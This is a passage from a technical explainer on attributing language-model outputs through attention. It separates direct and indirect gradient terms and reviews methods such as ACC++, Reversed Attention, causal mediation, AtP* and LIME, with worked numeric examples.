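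Removing the "Mary" feature from the query leaves scores of 1.6 for "Sue" and 1.4 for the competitor, and the weight on "Sue" drops to 0.550. Removing the aunt feature instead leaves scores of 3.4 and 0.4, and the weight on "Sue" barely changes, ending at 0.953. The aunt feature supplied 1.6 of the 5.0 points for "Sue", but it also supplied 1.4 points for the competitor, so it raised the weight on "Sue" only slightly.

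In the same example, if attending to "Sue" adds 1 to the output and attending to the first "Mary" adds 0, the output equals the weight on "Sue". The output then rises by 0.056 per unit of the "Mary" feature in the query and by 0.008 per unit of the aunt feature. These rates are the indirect terms. Both features have a direct term of zero in this head because the head takes no value from the position that supplies the query.

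### Which head carries the information

Explaining a head's score is useful only if the head matters for the prediction, so Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each edge passes through each head. The number of possible sequences of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. The researchers avoid this by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can still pass through several heads in the same layer, but not through a chain of heads across layers. The drawback is that effects that pass through the feed-forward blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

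For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carry "Sally" to the prediction attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from the attention scores of 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads but left it in the values. Haiku then predicted common aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". When they froze attention in all the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many to get this effect, which suggests that later heads normally compensate by attending where the altered heads no longer do.

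In the multiple-choice prompt, the relevant heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. Weakening this feature on option B's tokens and adding it to another option's tokens changed Haiku's answer. This explains the step that the frozen graph skipped, but not how the model identifies 1945 as correct. Reconstruction errors obscured the earlier part of the computation.

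The clearest case of attention determining an answer is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if the colour is changed to red. In both cases, later features receive strong input from features on the word "banana". These inputs don't make clear why the answers differ, because the difference is in which attention heads carry them. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. The two sets convert the information from "banana" into different signals.

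Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in only these heads' queries. The first set stopped attending to "banana", the second set started, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. With frozen attention, an analyst would see the information about the banana but would miss that the colour determines which head reads it.

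These are case studies of single prompts, and the researchers chose the features and heads to alter after inspecting the graphs. The method also explains scores one position at a time. As the aunt feature showed, a large contribution to a score may hardly affect the attention weight. Kamath and colleagues also have the scores for the competing positions, but they must look through them by hand to find the important ones.

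Researchers can also find the pairs without sparse autoencoders. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) locates the parts of query-key space that encode particular features, such as a word's semantic category, and divides each attention score among them. The remainder is the part of the score that the identified features don't explain.

### Tracing one attention weight back to its causes

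In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) explain the attention weight itself, so their calculation includes the competition between positions. Their method, ACC++, starts from one head and one pair of tokens. It uses a singular value decomposition to split the matrix that compares queries with keys into paired directions. A candidate signal is what one earlier component added to a token's vector along one of these directions.

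ACC++ then ranks the signals with Integrated Gradients, the method proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs together from a starting point to their actual values, averages each input's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the input's change. The scores sum to the total change in the output, here the attention weight.

In the "Mary Sue" example, when both query-side features are zero, all the scores are zero and "Sue" has a weight of 0.5. As the two features rise to their full activations, the weight rises by 0.461, and Integrated Gradients assigns 0.432 of this to "Mary" and 0.029 to the aunt feature. The aunt feature accounts for 32 percent of the score for "Sue" but only 6 percent of the rise in its weight. Gradient × Input at the end point gives 0.113 and 0.008, together about a quarter of the rise, because softmax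 has almost levelled off there.

ACC++ ranks the signals, then removes them one at a time from the top, recomputing the attention weight after each removal. It stops when the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed signals form the explanation. The method then repeats the process for the heads that wrote those signals. It needs one forward pass of the model and no second prompt for comparison.

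An earlier version of the method chose components and directions separately and used a linear substitute for softmax. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the new version reduced the average graph from 205 nodes and 639 edges to 85 nodes and 154 edges. In Gemma-2 2B, it reduced the average graph from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. The smaller graphs still pass the method's own test, because removing the listed signals lowers each traced weight below the threshold.

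Wang and colleagues concentrated on the name movers' queries. They expected the keys to contain little task-specific information, because the correct name comes early in the sentence. Franco and colleagues found from the graphs that this depends on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and a name mover uses that mark to find the name. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name comes first, and the same name mover relies instead on more general cues about sentence structure.

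GPT-2 small's graphs fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the graphs grouped by the wording of the sentence. An average over many prompts could therefore hide different ways of directing the same head. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for prompts in four languages, but partly different signals.

Another language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, such as "second item in a parallel pair". A signal counted as interpretable if a statistical test showed that its description fit the contexts that activate it better than random contexts. The share of interpretable signals was 63 percent in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive, since a language model also judged them. The method also doesn't trace what caused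 a feed-forward block to write its signal.

Explaining an attention weight covers only part of the indirect term, which also depends on how strongly the output responds to that weight. Franco and colleagues address this by starting from the heads that directly affect the prediction. They also removed subsets of the signals while the model was running, which often measurably affected its choice of name.

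### The gradient with respect to scores as a map

The ordinary backward pass already computes how the output responds to attention. *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) collects the derivatives of the training loss with respect to every query-key dot product in a head and displays them as a matrix, laid out like the attention weights. Each entry is the earlier score derivative $a_j(b_j - \bar b)$ divided by $\sqrt d$, where $b_j$ is now the derivative of the loss with respect to an attention weight. The $\sqrt d$ appears because Katz and Wolf differentiate with respect to the dot product before scaling. Multiplying the matrix by the keys gives the gradient for the queries, and multiplying its transpose by the queries gives the gradient for the keys. The whole indirect term therefore passes through these matrices, and freezing attention is equivalent to setting them to zero.

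The analyst chooses the target token on which the loss depends. A negative entry means that more attention from position $t$ to position $i$ would make the target more likely. One passage in the paper gives the opposite sign, but a figure caption agrees with the calculus.

Katz and Wolf prompted GPT-2 XL with "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of" and used its answer, "Florence", as the target. Among the model's 1,200 heads, the largest map favoured more attention to "Italy" and less to "France". In another example, a head of GPT-2 small gave most of its attention to an uninformative first token, while its map concentrated on the word that would have helped predict the target. Such a map shows how a change in attention would affect the prediction of the target, which may differ from what the head normally does.

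To test whether the maps identify important heads, they switched off every head, then restored the heads in order of map size. They plotted accuracy as the heads returned and measured the area under the curve, which is higher when the important heads return early. They compared this order with the one given by causal mediation, which replaces each head's output in turn and measures the effect. The table shows averages over six of their tasks on GPT-2 XL, such as naming a country's capital, with one or five solved examples in the prompt.

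| Order of heads | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Size of attention weights | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Causal mediation | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Size of Reversed Attention | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Ordering heads by their attention weights was worse than a random order, whereas the gradient maps were competitive with causal mediation. The maps also took much less compute, since they need one forward and one backward pass per example instead of a forward pass for every head. But restoring a head brings back its values as well as its attention pattern, so the test shows that the maps find useful heads, but not that those heads are useful because the input controls their attention.

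In a second experiment, Katz and Wolf averaged the gradient maps over training examples with known answers, then added a scaled version to the model's attention weights on new prompts, without changing the trained parameters. With no solved examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0.46 to 1.00 at picking the middle of three words, and from 0.00 to 0.94 at capitalising a word. Adding averaged attention weights instead gave accuracies of only 0.30 and 0.00.

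All the prompts in a task had the same length and format, so a map that always points to the middle word's position is enough to solve the first task. Without solved examples, accuracy improved less on tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose only from 0.00 to 0.08 at giving a word's opposite and from 0.03 to 0.16 at naming the next item in a series, although another model, OPT-1.3B, went from 0.09 to 0.53 on the series task. With one solved example in the prompt, the same intervention raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on opposites from 0.18 to 0.56.

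## Testing the split against actual changes to the input

Katz and Wolf improved some of GPT-2 XL's answers by making sizeable changes to its attention weights, although the gradients that guided them describe only vanishingly small changes. The direct and indirect terms add up exactly to the input gradient, but that gradient also describes only such small changes. When an analyst swaps a word or raises the value in a table column by a whole unit, the two terms can therefore mispredict the size of the change in the output, and even its sign.

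### Raising a feature by a whole unit

In the example with features 2, 1 and 0, the gradient for the third feature was −0.052, so raising that feature from 0 to 1 should lower the output by about 0.052. But when everything is recomputed, the output rises by 0.001. We can explain the difference with four runs, two of which combine the features from one input with the attention weights from the other.

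| Features | Attention weights | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | original (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 1.575 | |
| 2, 1, 1 | original | 1.665 | +0.090 |
| 2, 1, 0 | new (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) | 1.364 | −0.211 |
| 2, 1, 1 | new | 1.576 | +0.001 |

Changing only the value raises the output by 0.090, and changing only the weights lowers it by 0.211. These add up to −0.121, which is 0.122 below the actual change. The difference is the interaction, which equals the increase in the third weight (0.122) times the increase in the value (1). Neither mixed run includes this product, because each keeps either the weight or the value at its old level.

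The direct term exactly predicts the change in output when the attention weights are frozen, because the output is then linear in the values. When only the weights change, the indirect term predicts a fall of 0.142, but the output falls by 0.211 because the third weight grows faster as its score rises. The gradient's prediction has two errors that partly cancel, −0.069 from the curvature of softmax and +0.122 from the interaction between the changes in weights and values.

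Both errors shrink quickly as the step gets smaller. The interaction is 0.00085 for a step of 0.1 and 0.000008 for a step of 0.01.

### Attention as a mediator

Causal analysis has standard names for the changes in the two mixed runs. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin, called the mediator, has its own effect on the disease. The natural direct effect is the change when a patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the change when the patient does not take the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

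In a network, the attention weights can play the part of aspirin. Let $F(x, A)$ be the output for input $x$ when the analyst sets all attention weights to $A$, and let $A(x)$ be the weights that the model computes for $x$. For a change from $x$ to $x'$,

$$\text{natural direct effect} = F(x', A(x)) - F(x, A(x)),$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = F(x, A(x')) - F(x, A(x)).$$

For very small changes, dividing these effects by the size of the change gives the direct and indirect terms.

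Pearl proves that the total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. In the example, the natural indirect effect is −0.211, and moving the third feature back from 1 to 0 under the new weights lowers the output by 0.212, so the total effect is −0.211 − (−0.212) = 0.001. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but this isn't guaranteed in a model with attention.

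Under another convention, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total change by definition. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) measures the indirect effect at the new input, as $F(x', A(x')) - F(x', A(x))$, which counts the whole interaction as indirect. In the example, this indirect effect is −0.089, and adding it to the direct effect of 0.090 gives the total change of 0.001. Indirect effects of −0.211 and −0.089 can therefore describe the same change in the same model, so a reported value is ambiguous unless the report states the input at which it was measured.

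Sometimes almost the whole effect comes from interaction. Pearl describes a drug that works only with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated. The natural direct effect is zero because it compares having the drug with not having it while the patient takes no aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, although the treatment works. Attention produces the same pattern when a word with a value of 3 and nearly all the weight replaces a placeholder with a value of 0 and almost no weight. If the other values are 0, the output rises from 0 to about 3. But changing only the value has almost no effect because its weight is still tiny, and changing only the weights has no effect because every value is still 0.

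### Measuring both effects in language models

Natural effects are hard to measure in people because the same patient would have to be both treated and untreated, but a network can process the same sentence any number of times. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this repeatability to study gender bias in several versions of GPT-2.

One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the stereotype that the nurse is the woman, and "was screaming" goes against it. Vig and colleagues divided the probability of "was screaming" by that of "was caring", then measured the proportional change in this ratio when they changed "she" to "he". To measure the direct effect, they changed the pronoun but kept the original attention from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. To measure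 the indirect effect, they kept "she" but inserted the attention weights computed for "he".

In every model except the smallest, the indirect effect of all heads together was larger than the direct effect, so most of the pronoun's influence on this measure came through its attention weights. In GPT-2 small, changing these weights in 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing them in all heads. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5.

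The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect. To check how closely, Vig and colleagues measured each head's indirect effect twice, once with "she" in the sentence and once with "he". If the direct and indirect effects didn't interact, the two measurements would be equal. A line fitted through all heads and examples had a slope of 1.04, so the measurements agreed on average. The line explained 78 percent of the variation, so there may still be noticeable interaction in individual cases.

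This is encouraging, but the setup probably favours small interactions. The pronoun comes last in the prompt, and GPT-2 attends only to earlier words, so changing the pronoun doesn't change the values of the words before it. Most of the shifted attention weights therefore multiply the same values as before. Changing a word near the beginning could change many values and weights at once. The main results also come from examples selected for their large total effects. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 0.249 on the selected examples and 0.115 on all examples.

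The result was very different for neurons. On a set of prompts about professions, the effects of changing each neuron in GPT-2 small separately added up to 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Part of this gap may arise because the effect is measured as a proportional change in a ratio. Two changes that each double the ratio each have an effect of 1, for a total of 2, but together they quadruple it, which is an effect of 3. Even so, the gap shows that the sum of separate effects can be a poor estimate of the joint effect.

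### Saturation

The indirect term can also be close to zero for a feature that controls the output completely. Suppose two features have scores of 10 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. The first has a weight of 0.99995, so the output is almost 1. The derivative of the output with respect to the first score is about 0.00005, because softmax is nearly flat there. If a change in the query swaps the two scores, the gradient predicts a fall of about 0.0009, but the output falls by almost 1.

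The opposite error occurs when the scores start out equal and end far apart. With both scores at 0, the derivative is 0.25, so the linear estimate is that raising the first score by 10 raises the output by 2.5. But the output starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1, so it can rise by at most 0.5.

Saturation matters for attribution patching, a method for finding the parts of a model that cause a behaviour. Activation patching is the reliable way to test a part. It replaces the part's output with the output from a different prompt and reruns the rest of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that testing every part this way quickly takes too much compute, since Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change in each part's output by the gradient, which takes two forward passes and one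 backward pass for all parts together.

Kramár and colleagues compared the two methods on Pythia-12B. One pair of prompts asked which country a city is in, with Barcelona as the city in one prompt and Beijing in the other. Attribution patching ranked many important keys and queries far too low. Replacing many of these also changed attention by a large amount, as one would expect if saturation caused the low rankings.

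They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. They combine a new query with the original keys, calculate the new attention weights and multiply the change in each weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. In the example with swapped scores, the weights change by almost −1 and +1, and the derivatives are 1 and 0, so the estimate is a fall of almost 1, which is correct. Correcting all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes. In the Barcelona test, this correction greatly reduced the number of important parts that the method missed. The estimate is still not exact in a deep model, because the later layers can respond non-linearly.

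The full method, AtP\*, also corrects errors when two effects nearly cancel. If one effect is 1.00 and the other is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the negative effect by 10 percent gives −0.99 and shrinks the estimated total to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues use "direct" for effects that skip later layers, but the same problem can occur when the direct and indirect terms of the gradient have opposite signs.

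To disrupt the cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one extra backward pass per layer. Of the three worst misses this corrected, two were neurons whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation cannot explain it. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

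### Tokens that can replace each other

Deleting one of two similar tokens has little effect, as in the example with scores of 4, 4 and 0. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and values of 3, 3 and 0, so that the output is 2.7. Removing either of the first two tokens and recomputing the softmax lowers the output by 0.245, while removing both lowers it by 2.7, to zero. The two separate effects add up to 18 percent of the joint effect.

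Here the derivative describes the effect of changing one score correctly, but it cannot reveal what would happen if both changed. The proposition on attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* shows how small the derivative must be. The earlier score derivative $a_j(b_j - \bar b)$, in which $b_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to attention weight $a_i$, can also be written as

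$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = a_j\sum_k a_k\,(b_j - b_k).$$

Choose a threshold $\epsilon$ and suppose that all positions with a weight above it have the same $b$. Their differences are zero, so only positions with weights of at most $\epsilon$ remain in the sum:

$$\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j}\right| \;\le\; \epsilon\,a_j\sum_{k:\,a_k\le\epsilon}|b_j - b_k|.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.10$, the limit for the first token is 0.10 × 0.45 × 3 = 0.135, which equals the exact derivative in this example. The derivative with respect to the token's weight is 3.

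The paper's remedy changes the backward pass but not the model's output. It recomputes the softmax with all the scores divided by 2 (a temperature of 2) and uses these flatter weights in the softmax derivative. In the earlier example with scores of 4, 4 and 0, this raises the first score's derivative from 0.013 to 0.089, or to 0.045 if the backward pass also divides by the temperature. The derivative rises because the third token, whose value differs from the others, gets more weight.

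Flattening also raises the derivative for saturated scores. For scores of 10 and 0, the derivative rises from 0.00005 to 0.007 before any division by the temperature. The larger derivative predicts that the attention weight will fall by 0.13 when the scores swap, but the actual fall is about 1. Recomputing the softmax for the actual change is much more accurate, but it requires knowing which change to test.

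The complete method uses the flatter softmax, freezes the divisor in layer normalisation, and halves the gradient wherever two quantities computed from the input are multiplied together, including attention weights and values. Its result is therefore neither the direct term nor the total gradient. On a benchmark for finding the parts of a model behind a behaviour, it averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best gradient method that could run on every model and task. Higher scores mean that the selected parts reproduce more of the model's behaviour. The two methods performed about equally well on a second measure, which ignores the signs of the attributions.

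The flatter softmax probably accounts for little of the improvement. When the researchers removed one modification at a time and tested token attributions instead, dropping the flatter softmax usually reduced performance the least. On yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, they measured how much removing the highest-ranked tokens worsened Llama 3.2 1B's predictions. The full method scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 without the flatter softmax, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without frozen normalisation. Results for other models varied. Dropping the flatter softmax lowered the score of Qwen 2.5 3B on hate speech from 0.63 to 0.50, but raised that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on fact verification from 0.51 to 0.62.

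Self-repair seems to be common. The researchers found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. They looked only at the most important 1 percent of attention weights, and counted a case when at least two positions each held more than 1 percent of a query's attention and had nearly equal derivatives. These thresholds are arbitrary, so the counts show that self-repair occurs regularly but not how much of a model's behaviour it affects. The researchers also tested such cases directly by removing the two largest scores. Removing both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately.

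The joint effect is the right one to use if changing an early word would alter both scores, because an estimate for one score alone would be misleading. If the change would alter only one score, the small derivative is correct. The modified gradient always assumes that all competing scores change, which the paper describes as naive.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients handles finite changes by averaging gradients along a path, and the same averaging works for each term separately. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in feature $j$, and let $D_j(t)$ and $I_j(t)$ be its direct and indirect terms after a fraction $t$ of the change. Then

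$$y(x + \Delta) - y(x) = \sum_j \Delta_j\int_0^1 D_j(t)\,dt + \sum_j \Delta_j\int_0^1 I_j(t)\,dt.$$

The sum is exact because the two terms add up to the gradient at every point. In practice, an analyst replaces each integral with an average over a limited number of points and runs the two backward passes at each one.

When the third feature rises from 0 to 1, the averaged direct term is 0.144 and the averaged indirect term is −0.143. Their sum, 0.001, matches the actual change in the output. The natural effects are 0.090 and −0.211, so averaging adds 0.054 of the interaction to the direct term and 0.068 to the indirect term. A different path between the same inputs could divide the interaction differently. The averaged direct term also no longer describes one set of attention weights, because it is the average of a weight that grows from 0.090 to 0.212.

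Averaging the gradient solves the saturation problem if the points are close enough together. As the scores change from 10 and 0 to 0 and 10, they are equal at the midpoint, where softmax is steep. With five evenly spaced points and half weight on each end, the estimated fall is 1.32. With 21 points, it is 1.00.

Using a path solves the redundancy problem only if the path changes both tokens. Fading out just one of the two tokens that have a value of 3 gives the same small effect as removing it, 0.245. Fading out both at the same rate divides the joint effect equally, giving 1.35 to each.

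Averaging has had mixed results in practice. In the benchmark where the modified gradient scored 2.13, averaging over inputs raised attribution patching's score from 0.93 to 1.56. For token attributions on BoolQ, Integrated Gradients did better than Gradient × Input on Gemma-2 2B (0.51 vs. 0.09) but worse on Qwen 2.5 1.5B (0.00 vs. 0.27). One possible reason is that the intermediate inputs are blends of two token vectors, which a language model never receives in normal use.

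### What LIME measures

LIME uses the model's predictions for altered texts, not gradients. Lopardo and colleagues find that, for their one-layer classifier, LIME's coefficients are more closely connected to the direct term than to the total gradient, even though the network recomputes attention for every altered text.

They show that for long texts in which no word repeats and no token dominates the attention, a word's coefficient is approximately

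$$\frac{3}{2K}\sum_{\text{heads}} W_\ell\,(a_t v_t - a_{h,t}\,v_{h,t}).$$

The subscript $h$ marks the unknown-word placeholder that LIME inserts. The placeholder's value at position $t$ is $v_{h,t}$, and $a_{h,t}$ is the weight it would receive there if it filled every position. With the weights held fixed, the word contributes $a_t W_\ell v_t$ to a head. Multiplying the direct term by the word's embedding gives the same expression, so LIME's leading term matches the direct part of Gradient × Input, up to a constant factor and the subtraction of the placeholder's contribution.

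The formula cannot match LIME's coefficients in every model. Suppose every token, including the placeholder, has the same non-zero value. No replacement can then change the output, so all of LIME's coefficients are zero, but the formula gives a non-zero coefficient to any word that attracts more or less attention than the placeholder. Replacing a word that has a small attention weight also changes the attention on the other words, which changes a head's output $y$ by about $-y\,(a_{h,t} - a_t)$ in addition to the change in the word's own contribution. The formula omits this effect, so it should work best when the output is small compared with the individual values.

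Lopardo and colleagues compared the formula with LIME's coefficients on their test set and reported an average error of 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. The error is the length of the difference between the two coefficient vectors, so it is hard to judge without knowing the lengths of those vectors. In the example they plot, a negative review of 99 tokens, the formula closely matches the coefficients. LIME and frozen-attention attributions should therefore agree in such a classifier, and we can infer little from their agreement about the size of the indirect term.

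### Which interventions test which term

Testing the indirect term requires changing the attention weights separately from the values. An analyst can save the weights from an ordinary run on each of the two inputs and combine them as in the four-run example. The table lists the comparison for each quantity.

| Quantity | Intervention | Prediction to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Direct term | Change the input, keep the original weights | Direct term × change |
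| Indirect term | Keep the input, insert the weights from the changed input | Indirect term × change |
| Total gradient | Change the input, recompute the weights | Total gradient × change |
| A token's share of the output | Set the token's value to zero, keep the weights | Gradient × Input with frozen attention |

The last comparison is exact for a single attention layer followed by linear steps.

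The two inputs need the same number of tokens, or the saved attention weights will have the wrong shape. Swapping "she" for "he" meets this condition, but replacing a short name with a long one may not. With a fused kernel, the analyst can insert saved queries and keys instead of saved weights.

A useful test starts with a tiny change to a token's vector and then increases it. For a smooth model, halving a small step should cut the gap between prediction and measurement to about a quarter. A gap that shrinks only in proportion to the step points to an error in the code. Once the predictions agree for small steps, a gap at full size comes from the model's curvature or from interaction between the direct and indirect effects. The interaction is the total effect minus the measured direct and indirect effects. If it is large, any division of the change into two parts depends on a convention.

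Inserting attention weights from another input creates a combination of weights and values that the model would never produce by itself. Any test that separates weights from values has this problem, so an unusual output may partly reflect the unfamiliar combination. Small changes reduce this risk. For larger changes, replacing a word with a plausible alternative is safer than inserting random vectors.

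### How removing tokens can mislead

The most common test of an attribution is to delete a word, but there are several ways to do this. In the example with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, removing the first token from the softmax lowers the output by 0.245. Setting its value to 0 while keeping all the weights fixed lowers the output by 1.35. Replacing it with a placeholder whose value is 0 can lower the output even more if the placeholder receives more attention than the original token did. For example, the output falls by 2.13 if the exponential of the placeholder's score is four times that of the original token.

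Setting a token's value to zero with frozen attention weights tests the direct contribution. Removing the token from the softmax also includes the shift in attention, and replacing it with a placeholder adds the placeholder's own attention score and value. An attribution score that predicts one of these changes well may therefore fail on another. Lopardo and colleagues note that LIME's coefficient for a word is near zero when the word and the placeholder contribute about equally, so they recommend choosing the placeholder carefully. Trying several placeholders shows how much the result depends on this choice.

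Deleting the word from the text also moves later words to new positions and may make the sentence ungrammatical or unlike anything in the training data. The prediction can then change because the text is strange, even if the deleted word mattered little.

Deleting one word at a time also misses words that have close substitutes, so it helps to delete groups of words too. Testing every group is impossible for a long text because the number of groups doubles with each added word. Good groups to test first are tokens that receive substantial attention from the same query and have similar derivatives with respect to their attention weights, since these are the conditions for self-repair.

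To check for important parts that their gradient method missed, Kramár and colleagues replace many random subsets of the parts. For each part, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any part they have not tested individually. The calculation assumes that the effects of separate parts roughly add up. Parts that can substitute for each other violate that assumption, so suspected substitutes still need a test that removes them together.
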